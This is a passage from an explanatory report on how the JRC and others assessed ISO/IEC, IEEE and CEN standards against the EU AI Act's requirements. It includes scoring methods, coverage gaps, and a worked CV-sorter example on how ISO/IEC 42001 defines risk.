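The published results have the same weakness. Nearly the same standards came out on top for both kinds of reader, and Nativi and De Nigris named nine that suited either. According to their score sheets, none of the nine had been published. The authors also picked nine standards with the strongest scores on individual requirements. Six were in both groups, and they called these the core standards:

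- ISO/IEC 4213, on measuring classification performance
- ISO/IEC 5338, on the life cycle of AI systems
- ISO/IEC 23894, on risk management
- ISO/IEC 24027, on bias
- ISO/IEC 38507, on governance
- ISO/IEC 42001, on management systems

ISO/IEC 24027 is a technical report, the lowest type in the ranking. It could still reach the core because the formula adds the trait scores together, so a high score on one makes up for a low score on another. If the formula multiplied them, a score near zero on any trait would drag down the whole index. That would be more accurate for a company seeking the presumption of conformity, since a document without requirements can't provide it, however much relevant text it contains.

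Testing an index against such choices is standard practice in statistics. The JRC and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) co-wrote the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to combining several measures into one. The handbook treats uncertainty and sensitivity analysis as a separate step, and compares how countries rank under different ways of weighting and combining the same data. The two sets of weights in the 2021 report are a limited test of this kind, because they don't change the divisor in O(s), and that divisor is the reason ISO/IEC 38507 ranks ahead of ISO/IEC 23894.

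### The gaps the report flagged

At the level of whole requirements, no document scored very high on data governance, technical documentation or record keeping. To find more precise gaps, Nativi and De Nigris set the averages aside and looked for sub-requirements that none of the 22 documents matched. They reported three:

- data management and governance for high-risk systems that are not trained on data
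- keeping the technical documentation in a single file
- children's access to the system, as part of risk management

Legislators later rewrote the provisions behind the first and third. The authors doubted that the second needed a standard, because an annex to the proposed Act already set out in detail what the documentation must contain, and standards for other EU product laws don't usually cover documentation. They advised the Commission to consider how much standardisation the topic needed. An unmatched sub-requirement may therefore not need a standard.

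The evidence for the three gaps varies in strength. "Child" was one of the search terms for risk management, so the search would probably have found a passage about children. The search terms for data governance include machine-learning terms such as "training", "label" and "class imbalance", but none aimed at systems built from hand-written rules. General terms such as "data" and "quality" could still have found a relevant passage, but there would have been so many other results that the experts would have had to recognise it themselves.

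Record keeping narrowly avoided the list of gaps. One of its two sub-requirements concerns what the logs should contain, such as the period of each use and the people who verified a result. Only ISO/IEC 24668 matched that sub-requirement, and the experts gave this document 0.25 for record keeping despite two matches. A single passage that they apparently thought weak was therefore enough to hide a possible gap. An analyst could avoid this by separately listing the duties that only one document covers, or that documents cover only thinly.

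Feedback loops may have been a fourth gap. No score sheet shows a match for that sub-requirement, but it is also missing from the results table, so the experts may have found no matches or may not have assessed it.

### What a match can and cannot show

A yes-or-no match helps a committee decide where to read. If the experts found text on bias in one draft and none in another, the committee can start with the draft that has it. A 0 is fairly strong evidence that a document doesn't deal with a subject, provided the experts read the whole text and used suitable search terms. A 1 is much weaker evidence of coverage, because one relevant passage is enough to get it.

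One problem is that a sub-requirement can be very broad. The second sub-requirement on quality management contains 13 items, including data management, incident reporting and communication with authorities. Twelve documents matched it, but a document could match with just a passage on managing data, even if it didn't cover what to do after a serious incident.

The scores also don't reflect how deeply a standard covers a topic. ISO/IEC 5259-2 is entirely about measuring data quality, while ISO/IEC 38507 is about governing an organisation's use of AI and has some text on data sets. Both scored 0.5 on data governance, so a data engineer can't use the score to choose between them.

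Following a standard with a full score would not necessarily satisfy the law. Nativi and De Nigris described the three documents with full marks on human oversight as giving "mostly a broad guidance". This finding of insufficient coverage comes from the experts' reading, not from the index.

The method also counts a match whether the passage uses "shall", which marks a requirement, or "should", which marks a recommendation. Four documents scored 1 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and two of them, ISO/IEC TR 5469 and ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, are technical reports. The suitability index does include document type, but only as one number for the whole document, so it can't separate requirements from recommendations within the same standard.

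The JRC later tightened these rules in *Artificial Intelligence Standardisation Landscape Update* (Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues, 2023), which excluded technical reports and drafts unlikely to be ready in time. This assessment showed more gaps than the 2021 study. It also replaced the yes-or-no match with an expert estimate of breadth multiplied by depth.

Nativi and De Nigris gave further caveats about their scores. The eight requirements overlap, so a standard is often relevant to several of them. Different committees write the standards independently, so two high-scoring standards may duplicate each other in places or complement each other, and the scores don't show which. Standards also build on other standards, and Nativi and De Nigris recommended mapping these links later. They expected about 50 more AI standards by the end of 2023, some of which might close the gaps. They also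 stated that the mapping did not mean the Commission endorsed any standard.

The method also does not take into account the purpose of a passage. A clause on identifying risks counts as a match for the Act's risk management requirement whether it concerns harm to the public or to the company's own objectives. ISO/IEC 42001 matched five of the six sub-requirements on risk management and all the scored ones on quality management. Yet in 2024 the JRC brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* described it as "not aligned in objectives and approach" with the Act.

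## Expert review, requirement by requirement: the 2023 and 2024 analyses

After 2021 the JRC replaced yes-or-no matches with expert reviews of each legal requirement. At first the experts still turned their judgements into scores. By October 2024 the JRC had dropped the scores and described in words what each area lacked.

### How the experts reviewed a standard

In January 2023 Soler Garrido and colleagues published their report on eight IEEE documents, using full texts that IEEE supplied even where they were unfinished. The reviewers were JRC researchers and co-authors of the report. They worked in five steps:

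1. Two experts read the same document separately, each with the same questionnaire.
2. Each answers six general questions. Does the document deal with AI? Does it apply across sectors? Is it mature and detailed enough to use? Could a provider show, and an assessor check, that a system follows it? What is missing? What does it add to other standards?
3. Each goes through the relevant articles of the proposed Act, noting which clauses address which paragraphs and how deeply.
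4. The two meet and agree on one review, with a traffic-light rating for each general question and a score from 0 to 1 for each requirement.
5. Different experts compare the most promising documents with the closest ISO/IEC standards.

The score is roughly breadth multiplied by depth. A standard that addresses every paragraph of an article but gives only a quarter of the detail a provider needs scores about 1 × 0.25 = 0.25, whereas it would have received full marks under the 2021 method.

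The product also has a weakness: two standards with the same score can leave a provider with quite different gaps to fill, because breadth here means the share of an article's paragraphs covered, not the range of risks. IEEE 7000, on ethical design, and IEEE P7003, on bias, both scored 0.56 on risk management. P7003 covers only risks from bias, but does so throughout the system's life, while IEEE 7000 covers ethical risks in general, but mostly only until the system has been developed.

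Having two experts read each document makes it less likely that one person's oversight decides the result. But the report gives only the agreed scores, so a reader can't tell which ones the experts initially disagreed on, or by how much. Soler Garrido and colleagues advise against relying on the scores without the written reviews.

### What the IEEE documents covered

Five of the eight documents were standards or draft standards. The other three, from IEEE's ethics certification programme, list criteria and the evidence an assessor should ask for, such as test reports or records of who approved a decision.

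Soler Garrido and colleagues gave the scores below. A dash means the reviewers did not score the requirement because the document covered it only slightly or not at all.

| IEEE document | Risk management | Data | Record keeping | Transparency | Human oversight | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Quality management |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7000, ethical design | 0.56 | 0.25 | – | 0.33 | – | – | – |
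| P7001, transparency | – | – | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.38 | – | – |
| P7003, bias | 0.56 | 0.60 | – | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.12 | – |
| 7010, human well-being | 0.38 | – | – | – | – | – | 0.12 |
| P2841, deep learning evaluation | 0.20 | – | – | – | – | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Accountability criteria | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Transparency criteria | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
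| Bias criteria | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 | – | 0.38 |

Only six of the 36 scores reach 0.5, and none reaches 1, which would mean full coverage of an article at the best level of detail. Adding up a column doesn't give the documents' combined coverage, since two of them may deal with the same paragraphs. The risk management column sums to 2.58, but a provider that followed all eight documents could still miss part of Article 9.

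The certification criteria score on almost every requirement because they are broad, but they are also vague. The reviewers found terms such as "appropriate", "adequate" and "right mechanism" in the transparency criteria, with little guidance on how an assessor should award points. They judged about half of the accountability criteria to be repetitive, abstract or not directly applicable to the Act. IEEE later published a process for applying the criteria. The JRC thought this process might solve some of these problems but had not reviewed it in full.

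### The gaps that IEEE's work was said to fill

The JRC worked from a newer list of gaps, which had come out of discussions in JTC 21's advisory group on strategy, rather than the three it had reported in 2021. The IEEE documents were most useful for bias, record keeping and human oversight, and one offered a different approach to risk management.

ISO and IEC had a technical report on bias, ISO/IEC TR 24027, which describes its sources and ways to measure it but sets no requirements. They had also started a technical specification, ISO/IEC 12791, but it was little more than an outline. P7003 was further along. Providers that follow it identify who might be affected, check for data that stands in for a protected characteristic (a postcode can reveal ethnicity, for instance), test in different settings and document the result. The JRC recommended using P7003 in Europe, possibly through a trustworthiness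 standard that JTC 21 was planning.

Soler Garrido and colleagues call all the standards they reviewed mature, which is too generous to P7003. They found unfinished sections in it, with gaps in the part on fairness metrics and little detail on when a bias is justified. It was a promising source of text for a European standard, but a company could not yet have used it to determine whether its CV-sorting software was fair.

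The strongest result in the table is for record keeping. Many standards cover log formats, but the JRC had found little on what AI systems specifically should record. P7001 specifies logging timestamped inputs, outputs and decisions, as well as the system's intermediate states, so that investigators can reconstruct an incident.

Nativi and De Nigris had found mostly broad guidance on human oversight. P7001 adds more specific material on helping people understand the system. It defines levels of transparency that an assessor can test. The first two rely on documentation and interactive training, and the higher ones require the system to explain its decisions. P7001 has much less on how people intervene in or stop the system, for which the JRC pointed to ISO/IEC TS 8200, a specification on controllability that was still at an early stage.

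The higher levels also raised a technical problem, because some methods for explaining AI decisions give different explanations for the same case when run twice, and some explanations may not reflect how the system reached its decision. A companion document, ISO/IEC TS 6254, catalogues explanation methods, but the version the JRC read did not compare how mature they were. An explanation can also increase automation bias by making a wrong output look well founded. The JRC therefore advised standards writers not to neglect simpler means, such as clear interfaces and well-calibrated confidence scores, and noted that the Act does not require every high-risk system to be explainable.

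The accountability criteria scored higher than P7001 on human oversight (0.56 against 0.38), but the JRC singled out P7001. The written reviews suggest that P7001 was more useful despite its lower score, because it has testable levels that a standards committee could reuse, whereas the criteria list evidence without much detail on how to produce it.

On risk management, the JRC compared IEEE 7000 with ISO/IEC 23894. The ISO/IEC standard describes a general process for identifying, analysing and evaluating risks, which fits Article 9 in outline. But it is mostly guidance, and it concerns risks to the organisation. It also lacks detail on three things that Article 9 needs:

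- how the requirements for high-risk systems affect one another;
- what to do and say about the risks that remain after mitigation;
- how to test the system, including the procedures and metrics.

IEEE 7000 starts from the product instead. Designers consult the people concerned, turn their values into requirements and trace each requirement to a feature or control in the system, so an assessor can follow the links between them. However, the standard lets its users choose the values, so a company could follow every step and still give too little weight to fundamental rights. The JRC wanted any European version to put the Act's concerns first and cover operation and monitoring after sale.

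The remaining two standards added less. P2841 lists aspects of a deep-learning model to evaluate, but it concentrates on models that sort inputs into categories and overlaps with more technical ISO/IEC documents. IEEE 7010 measures well-being through indicators such as survey answers, which may reveal a technology's effects across a population but are a poor way to find a fault in one product.

### Comparing the law with planned standards

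In May 2023 the JRC assessed JTC 21's preliminary work plan, which combined international standards that Europe might adopt with new ones that the committee would write. The report's keywords include all ten requested areas, among them conformity assessment, which the January study had left out.

Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act*, found that the international standards under consideration already partly covered the Act's requirements. JTC 21 had already planned dedicated European standards for many of the remaining gaps. Where the plan needed more attention, the researchers pointed to other existing standards when they could, or proposed additions to the scope of the future standards.

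This approach separates gaps in existing standards from gaps in the plan for new ones. ISO/IEC 23894 lacks testing procedures, but this was a gap only in existing standards, because in January the JRC had expected a planned European standard on AI risks to supply them. It was therefore more useful for the committee to ask whether the scope of that planned standard was wide enough.

A company can't follow a standard that is only planned, though, and most of the requested standards were still unfinished in October 2026. A table that marks a requirement as "addressed" because a committee has opened a project would mislead anyone who needs to comply now, so existing and planned text belong in separate columns.

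By May 2024 the JRC was describing problems beyond missing topics. At a Commission webinar, whose slides were published as *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024), Soler Garrido listed four shortcomings of ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001. The standards' objectives and terms, including the definition of risk, differ from the Act's. They focus more on organisations than on products. They offer guidance and few requirements. They also leave out some of the Act's technical content, which is the only one of the four shortcomings that a search for missing topics would find.

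The slide applies all four points to both standards, but the third fits ISO/IEC 23894 better. ISO/IEC 23894 is called guidance in its title, while companies can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001.

### Six qualities of a usable standard

The webinar slides also contained an early list of qualities that standards for the Act should have. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* developed it in October 2024, after the Act had become law. The six qualities apply to every area of the request:

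1. The standard addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and not just to the objectives of the organisation using AI.
2. It concerns the AI system or product, from the first idea to monitoring and updates after sale.
3. It sets clear requirements that someone can verify, without an excessive burden.
4. It applies across sectors and types of system as far as possible, with extra rules for particular sectors or technologies where necessary.
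5. It reflects current AI techniques, including generative AI, which many existing international standards do not address.
6. It fits together with the other standards, and makes clear where requirements depend on each other or conflict.

The third and fourth qualities are in tension, because a rule that applies to both a surgical robot and a CV sorter will usually be less specific than one written for either. Suppose 10 of 100 applicants are suitable for a job. A sorter that rejects everybody is 90% accurate but useless. A general standard can't fix this by demanding 95% accuracy, but it can require the provider to choose a measure that counts missed candidates, set a threshold before testing and justify both in light of the risks.

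For most of the areas, the JRC accepts that standards can't specify in advance every risk treatment, logged event, oversight measure, accuracy threshold, robustness technique or security control. It proposes that they instead set rules for how providers make, test and document these choices. A reviewer looking for gaps then has to check whether the standard gives criteria for choosing, rather than only a list of available techniques.

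Such rules can still leave too much to the provider. A provider might thoroughly document a poor choice of metric, and an assessor could object only if the standard's criteria were strict enough. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), which examines this problem in assessing robustness under the Act, found that current work on robustness standards was mostly general, with little evidence of specifications for particular sectors or uses. For robustness, at least, few of the additional rules envisaged in the fourth quality had appeared.

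### What each area still needed

The table below gives the findings of *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* for nine of the ten areas. It omits the tenth, cybersecurity, which has a separate literature. Where the JRC describes an ISO/IEC document without naming it, the name comes from the January 2023 analysis.

| Area | Existing international work | What was missing in October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
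| Risk management | ISO/IEC 23894 and related work, with different aims and definitions | A process centred on harm to people, with tests showing that safeguards work |
| Data governance and quality | Data standards that serve an organisation's broader objectives | Measures tied to the system's risks, criteria for choosing quality metrics, and evidence that the choices work |
| Record keeping | None named | A minimum set of information to log, and rules for planning, testing and documenting the logs |
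| Transparency | A taxonomy in preparation, ISO/IEC 12792 | Requirements on the content and structure of the information given to users |
| Human oversight | None named | Rules for selecting oversight measures and testing whether they reduce risk |
| Accuracy | Standards in preparation for some types of system, such as language processing and computer vision | General rules for choosing, measuring and reporting suitable metrics and thresholds |
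| Robustness | Techniques for some types of system, as in the ISO/IEC 24029 documents | General rules for choosing measures, and the conditions under which to test them |
| Quality management | Some relevant clauses in ISO/IEC 42001 | A system focused on the product, the Act's risks and legal compliance, including monitoring after sale |
| Conformity assessment | General ISO standards for assessors, known as the CASCO toolbox | Procedures adapted to AI, and criteria for assessors' competence |

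Of the areas reviewed, transparency and conformity assessment had the best starting points. For transparency, the JRC thought the ISO/IEC taxonomy could be a solid foundation if its final version covered everything the Act requires, including risks to individuals and society. A European standard could then focus on what providers must include in the instructions and how to make them understandable. For conformity assessment, general procedures already existed and other standards would define what to check, so the new work could be narrow.

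Risk management needed a more basic change. The JRC suggested European product safety standards as a model, because they also deal with harm from products. These standards would not be enough on their own, since AI changes through software updates and can affect fundamental rights as well as physical safety. A medical device provider may have decades of practice estimating the chance of injury, but little experience estimating the chance of discrimination.

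The main gap on data was the link between a dataset and the harm it could cause. The Act emphasises whether data are representative, correct and complete, but no single measure of these qualities suits every system. Standards therefore need to specify how providers should define and measure them for a given use. The JRC also wanted standards to address the increasingly complicated origins of data in modern systems, where a fault in one source may cause problems much later.

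JTC 21 was already looking at the JRC's work in this area. CEN-CENELEC's 2024 technical report *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* has a section on JRC research and data-related standards.

Relevant text did exist for record keeping and human oversight, although their entries read "None named". In January 2023 the JRC recommended parts of IEEE's draft P7001 for both, but the 2024 brief does not discuss IEEE's standards, so a committee member who read only the brief could have missed the draft.

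The brief calls for tests of whether human oversight measures prevent or reduce risk, with people taking part where needed. This goes further than checking whether a standard mentions the right measures. For example, a stop button could pass an inspection of the system's features but fail such a test.

Less of the evidence behind these findings is public than for the IEEE documents. For most areas, the brief describes what standards should contain and mentions existing work in a sentence or two. It does not list the clauses its authors compared with each article or give scores. For risk objectives and definitions, it refers readers to the May 2023 analysis and the 2024 webinar. The brief is therefore a good guide to what a committee should write, but a weak basis for deciding whether a particular ISO/IEC standard covers, say, Article 12.

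### From independent advice to official review

The JRC's analyses do not bind the Commission, although the JRC is part of it. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* includes a disclaimer that its views are "purely those of the authors" and not necessarily the Commission's official position. The report on IEEE standards has a similar disclaimer. A provider can't cite either paper as proof that following a standard is enough to comply with the Act, and the Commission could reject a draft standard that met all six qualities.

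The analyses are still useful evidence of what the Commission is likely to want. Three of the 2024 brief's seven authors, Tatjana Evas, Antoine-Alexandre André and Thierry Boulangé, are thanked in the January 2023 report as colleagues from DG CNECT, the Commission department responsible for digital policy. DG CNECT also contains the AI Office, which supervises the Act's implementation.

In February 2025 the Commission carried out an official review of its own, covering all the draft harmonised standards for the Act. The European Commission described it in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who had opened an inquiry in September 2025 into how these standards are made. About a dozen officials from DG CNECT and the JRC took part. They used a checklist that the Commission and CEN-CENELEC had agreed for the consultants who normally assess harmonised standards. Among other things, it asks whether:

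- the text is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices;
- the tests are reproducible and can show objectively that a product meets the law;
- the standard avoids interpreting the law or repeating it unsuitably;
- the requirements concern the product's design and properties, and not the company's competence or resources.

The last question suits most of the requested areas, but it fits quality management poorly because the Act itself regulates the provider's procedures there. A reviewer who applied the question literally would fault any standard that did what Article 17 requires.

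The officials found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards worked together, and the standards' structure and scope. The first two closely match the JRC's third and sixth qualities. This overlap shows that the concerns of the 2024 brief carried over into the European Commission's checks of actual drafts, but it isn't independent confirmation because JRC staff took part in both exercises. The Commission did not tell the Ombudsman which drafts had which problems, so its account can't replace a published article-by-article comparison.

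The Commission also told the Ombudsman that its own staff, mainly from the AI Office with support from the JRC, would do the final assessment using the same checklist. The JRC has meanwhile moved on to publishing about other parts of AI policy. King & Spalding's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) describes two JRC publications from April 2026, one on how EU policy is developed and the other on how public administrations use AI. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* reports six more on regulating general-purpose models.

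Outside researchers still want a more detailed comparison. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls for a systematic check of ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 42005 against Articles 9 to 15, and a separate check against the duties for general-purpose models. ISO/IEC 42005, which gives guidance on assessing an AI system's impacts, came out in 2025, after the JRC's brief.

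## Checking whose risks a standard manages: the case of ISO/IEC 42001

A standard can cover every topic in a law and still not serve the law's purpose, because it may protect someone other than the people the law protects. The AI Act requires providers to identify, assess and reduce risks to people. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management systems, also requires companies to identify, assess and treat risks, so the two look alike on a checklist of topics. To judge whether the standard meets the Act's requirements, an analyst has to ask whose losses it counts as risks and whether following it establishes anything about a particular product.

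### Competing definitions of risk

ISO 31000, ISO's general risk management standard, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad. If a company hopes to sell 1,000 licences, selling 1,500 is as much an effect of uncertainty as selling 500. The objectives are those of the organisation applying the standard.

Product safety uses a different definition of risk. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which committees use when they write safety standards, defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Risk in this sense is always negative, and harm counts whether or not it affects the manufacturer's plans.

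| Text | What risk means | Whose losses count |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 | Effect of uncertainty on objectives | Depends on the organisation's objectives |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Effect of uncertainty | The organisation's, individuals' and society's, weighed by the organisation's own criteria |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | Probability and severity of harm | Harm to health, property or the environment |
| AI Act, Articles 3 and 9 | Probability and severity of harm | Harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights |

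The Act uses the same formula as Guide 51 but covers different harms. If a CV sorter unfairly rejects an applicant, nobody is injured and nothing is damaged, so the case fits badly under Guide 51. The Act covers it because Article 9 includes risks to fundamental rights, one of which is freedom from discrimination. The October 2025 draft of the European quality management standard, CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, includes "interference with the fundamental rights" of a person or group in its definition of harm. A standard that copied only the product-safety formula would therefore leave a gap.

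ISO/IEC 42001 omits the words "on objectives" from its definition of risk, but its requirements still tie risk to objectives. Clause 6.1.2 of the standard's text, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), requires a company to identify "risks that aid or prevent achieving its AI objectives". The company sets these objectives itself. They can concern health and safety as well as finance, and a company that made fair treatment of applicants an objective would have to treat unfair rejections as a risk. The ISO definition is therefore compatible with protecting people, but a company can also choose objectives that have little to do with them.

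### One hiring system, two risk processes

Suppose a firm that sells a CV sorter to employers finds in testing that the sorter rejects 10% of suitable applicants with continuous careers but 30% of those who have taken a career break, most of whom are women. About 400 suitable applicants with career breaks go through the sorter each year, so it rejects about 120 of them, 80 more than it would at the 10% rate.

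The table follows this invented case through a process centred on the firm and one centred on the applicants.

| Step | Centred on the firm | Centred on the applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted event | Someone brings a discrimination claim | The sorter rejects a suitable applicant |
| Probability | 2% a year | 30% for those with career breaks, 10% for others |
| Consequence | A loss of €500,000 | A lost chance of a job, for 80 extra people a year |
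| Limit set in advance | An expected loss of €25,000 a year | A difference of 2 percentage points |
| Result | An expected loss of €10,000, within the limit | A difference of 20 points, far over the limit |
| Decision | Sell the sorter as it is | Correct it and test again before selling it |

Both processes start from the same test results, but the firm estimates the probability of a different event in each. Applicants rarely learn why an employer turned them down, so few will complain. This reduces the risk to the firm but worsens the harm to applicants, because people can't challenge an unfair decision they don't know about. Under the draft European standard, the severity of a harm depends partly on whether it can be remedied, how many people it affects and whether they are under 18.

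The available remedies differ too. ISO 31000 allows an organisation to share a risk through insurance or contracts, so the firm could insure itself against claims or make employers responsible for them in its terms of sale. Either would reduce the firm's expected loss without changing the outcome for any applicant. Article 9(5) of the Act, by contrast, requires the provider to first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible.

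A process centred on the firm would sometimes lead to the right decision. For large companies, the Act's maximum fine for breaches of providers' duties is at least €15 million. A 2% chance of a €15 million fine is an expected loss of €300,000, which is enough for the firm to correct the sorter. But the fine has this effect only if the firm expects the authorities to notice. If following a standard centred on the firm also gave the firm the presumption of conformity, it would have less reason to fear a fine and so to correct the sorter.

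### The same case under ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 fits neither column exactly. It requires the firm to look at the applicants, which a purely firm-centred process would not, but it leaves the firm to decide how much they matter. The decision would go through these clauses:

1. **Interested parties (4.2).** The firm lists the people and organisations relevant to its management system, and what they need. Applicants belong on the list. The firm then decides which of those needs the system will address.
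2. **Risk criteria (6.1.1).** The firm sets its own criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones.
3. **Risk assessment (6.1.2).** The firm must assess the potential consequences for "the organization, individuals and societies", which here includes the 80 extra rejections. It then compares the results with its criteria.
4. **Risk treatment (6.1.3).** The firm chooses its safeguards, and a designated manager approves the plan and accepts the remaining risk.

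Two firms could make opposite decisions about the same sorter and both conform to the standard. A firm whose criteria include the limit of 2 percentage points would have to treat the problem, while one whose criteria cover only expected losses could record the 80 rejections and accept them. An auditor might question criteria that gave no weight to consequences for individuals, but the clause doesn't set a minimum weight.

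A note to clause 6.1.1 suggests that companies can use their sector's definition of risk, such as the one in Guide 51. But notes in ISO standards contain no requirements, and Guide 51 doesn't cover discrimination.

The Act also leaves the provider to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it doesn't set the limit of 2 percentage points either. But it restricts that decision much more. The provider must consider health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce the risks as far as technically feasible, and test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance. The risk clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 have no equivalent restriction.

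Annex A of the standard lists reference controls, which are measures a company can use to manage AI risks. The company must compare its own measures with this list, but it may leave out a control if it justifies doing so, for instance because its risk assessment found the control unnecessary. A mapping that counts an Annex A control as coverage should therefore mark it as conditional. In the example, the firm's choice of risk criteria could determine whether the control applies.

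ISO/IEC 42001 requires a commitment to meet "applicable requirements", which include the law, so an EU provider that ignored discrimination would break that commitment. This defence of the standard is correct but circular. A harmonised standard is meant to specify how to meet the law, and this clause only refers the company back to it.

Comparing the standard with another voluntary framework may not reveal any of this. NIST has published a crosswalk, a table that pairs items in its AI Risk Management Framework with clauses in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. One item bases the level of risk management on "the organization's risk tolerance", and the crosswalk pairs it with clauses 6.1.1 to 6.1.3. The match is reasonable, but both texts let the organisation set its own tolerance, so comparing them can't show that the Act requires more.

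### Managing an organisation and assuring a product

Even if a firm chose strict, person-centred criteria, its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would still cover its management system, whereas Articles 9 to 15 of the Act apply to each high-risk AI system it sells.

*Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, from an industry group called the AIQI Consortium, says that an organisation can seek certification for a single department. A firm could therefore certify its customer service team while another team builds its CV sorter. The FAQ also says that a new company may be able to get certified before it is fully operational, if it can show that suitable policies and procedures are in place. Such a certificate could be accurate and deserved, but it could not show that the company's CV sorter treats applicants fairly, because the sorter might not exist yet.

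The standard also leaves much of the technical work to other documents. According to its introduction, it "avoids specific guidance on management processes", and companies are expected to use other frameworks for risk management, the system's life cycle and data quality. An auditor can check that the firm has a process for testing its sorter, keeps records and corrects mistakes, but would need a rule from another source to judge whether a 20-point difference is too large.

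Testing the product alone would not be enough either. The firm may retrain the sorter, change a supplier or discover a fault after sale, and a good test result from last year is little evidence of how the firm would handle any of these. The Act therefore also regulates the provider's quality management, in Article 17. A management system standard clearly belongs there, provided its procedures are tied to each product. CEN's October 2025 draft has one clause on risks to the functioning of the management system and another, in its chapter on making the product, on the risks of the AI system.

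ISO/IEC 42001 covers products to some extent, since its definition of performance includes the results of using AI systems as well as those of the management system. The company must decide what to monitor, and in practice this discretion can leave monitoring limited. The AI Standards Hub, a British programme, found that few of the organisations adopting the standard had added to their existing monitoring, and that some monitored their AI systems ad hoc. Many were still at an early stage, so this is weak evidence about how a mature management system would perform.

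### How the assessment of ISO/IEC 42001 changed

In 2021 an early draft of ISO/IEC 42001 got the highest score of the 22 documents in the JRC's index. ISO and IEC published the finished standard in December 2023, and some lawyers expected it to have legal force in Europe. The law firm DLA Piper wrote in *The role of harmonised standards as tools for AI act compliance* (January 2024) that CEN and CENELEC would probably adopt the standard, and that it would "therefore gain the status of a harmonised European standard".

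The argument is missing a step at "therefore", because CEN and CENELEC can adopt an international standard without offering it as support for any law, and even a harmonised standard still needs the Commission's citation. DLA Piper mentioned this condition elsewhere in the article but still concluded that the standard would help companies benefit from the presumption of conformity.

By October 2024 the JRC was describing the standard as "not aligned in objectives and approach" with the Act. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* supports this judgement by citing the Commission webinar of May 2024, where Soler Garrido criticised the standard's definition of risk and its focus on organisations.

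Between the standard's top score and the later finding of poor fit, ISO and IEC finished the text, legislators adopted the final Act with its own definition of risk, and the JRC moved to a harder question than whether the standard had a passage on risk. No clause-by-clause comparison has been published, so it isn't possible to say exactly how much each change contributed. But the harder question alone could explain the reversal, even if the standard got no worse, because a clause can cover a topic fully and still leave the decisive criteria to the company.

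European adoption then went ahead separately from the Act. According to CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, the standard went out for public enquiry in November 2025. In February 2026, while the enquiry was open, the European Trade Union Confederation's (ETUC's) *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which covers JTC 21's work, stated that the adopted standard is "not intended to be harmonised under the AI Act" and named EN 18286 as the candidate instead. ETUC provides the newsletter's secretariat. A JTC 21 task group reviews the newsletter, but it isn't an official position of the committee.

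The European version, CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), followed in March. The "EN" in its name means only that the European bodies have adopted the text, but a buyer could easily mistake it for a sign that following the standard gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

### How far ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 42005 answer the objections

The JRC's general complaint that international standards tend to protect organisations' objectives is only partly fair to ISO/IEC 42001. Besides a risk assessment, the standard requires a separate process, in clause 6.1.4, for assessing how AI systems could affect individuals, groups and societies. This assessment must cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. *AI system impact assessment*, a guide to the clause from the compliance software company Cyberday, explains that an organisation must document the results and use them in its risk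 assessment.

In the hiring example, this clause makes it much harder for the firm to overlook the rejected applicants. A competent assessment would identify people with career breaks as a group that the sorter could harm. That finding then goes into the same risk assessment, where the firm compares it with its own criteria. Because of this clause, it would be wrong to say that the standard ignores people, but the clause doesn't set a limit on how much harm to them is acceptable.

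A newer standard gives more detail on this step. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), better known as ISO/IEC 42005, is a 39-page guide to assessing effects on people and society. Its contents include:

- the purpose of the AI system, its data, its models and the setting in which people will use it
- the people whom it directly affects, and other interested parties
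- benefits and harms, including those from failures and foreseeable misuse
- thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses
- measures to address the harms, and later monitoring and review.

The guide also has annexes on using it with ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk management. The guide helps with both objections because it starts from the people affected and describes a particular AI system in its setting. A firm that followed it would have a record of who the sorter might harm and how, which would be useful evidence for the Act's risk management duties.

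However, ISO/IEC 42005 contains only guidance, so on its own it can't support a presumption of conformity. It is also stronger on describing effects than on acting on them. A second crosswalk from NIST compares it with the American framework and lists no matching clause for three of the framework's items on managing risk, including one on prioritising and responding to the risks an assessment has found. The guide has a clause on measures to address harms, but it is in the chapter on documenting the assessment. A firm could describe the unfair rejections thoroughly, record a planned measure and still have no test that the sorter must pass before sale.

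The JRC also suggested that new European standards could refer to the relevant clauses of ISO/IEC 42001. The clauses on staff competence, responsibilities, documents and correcting failures are likely candidates, because a company needs these whichever definition of risk it uses. The draft of EN 18286 included an annex that set its clauses beside those of ISO/IEC 42001. The law firm CMS concluded from this in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* that "most organisations can adapt rather than rebuild".

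That is plausible for the administrative parts of a management system. The firm in the example could keep its training records, document controls and procedures for correcting faults. But it would have to replace its risk criteria, which were based on expected losses, and show with tests that the sorter met the new ones. The firm can't judge from a table of corresponding clauses how much work that would take, because two clauses on risk assessment may have matching titles and still lead to different decisions.

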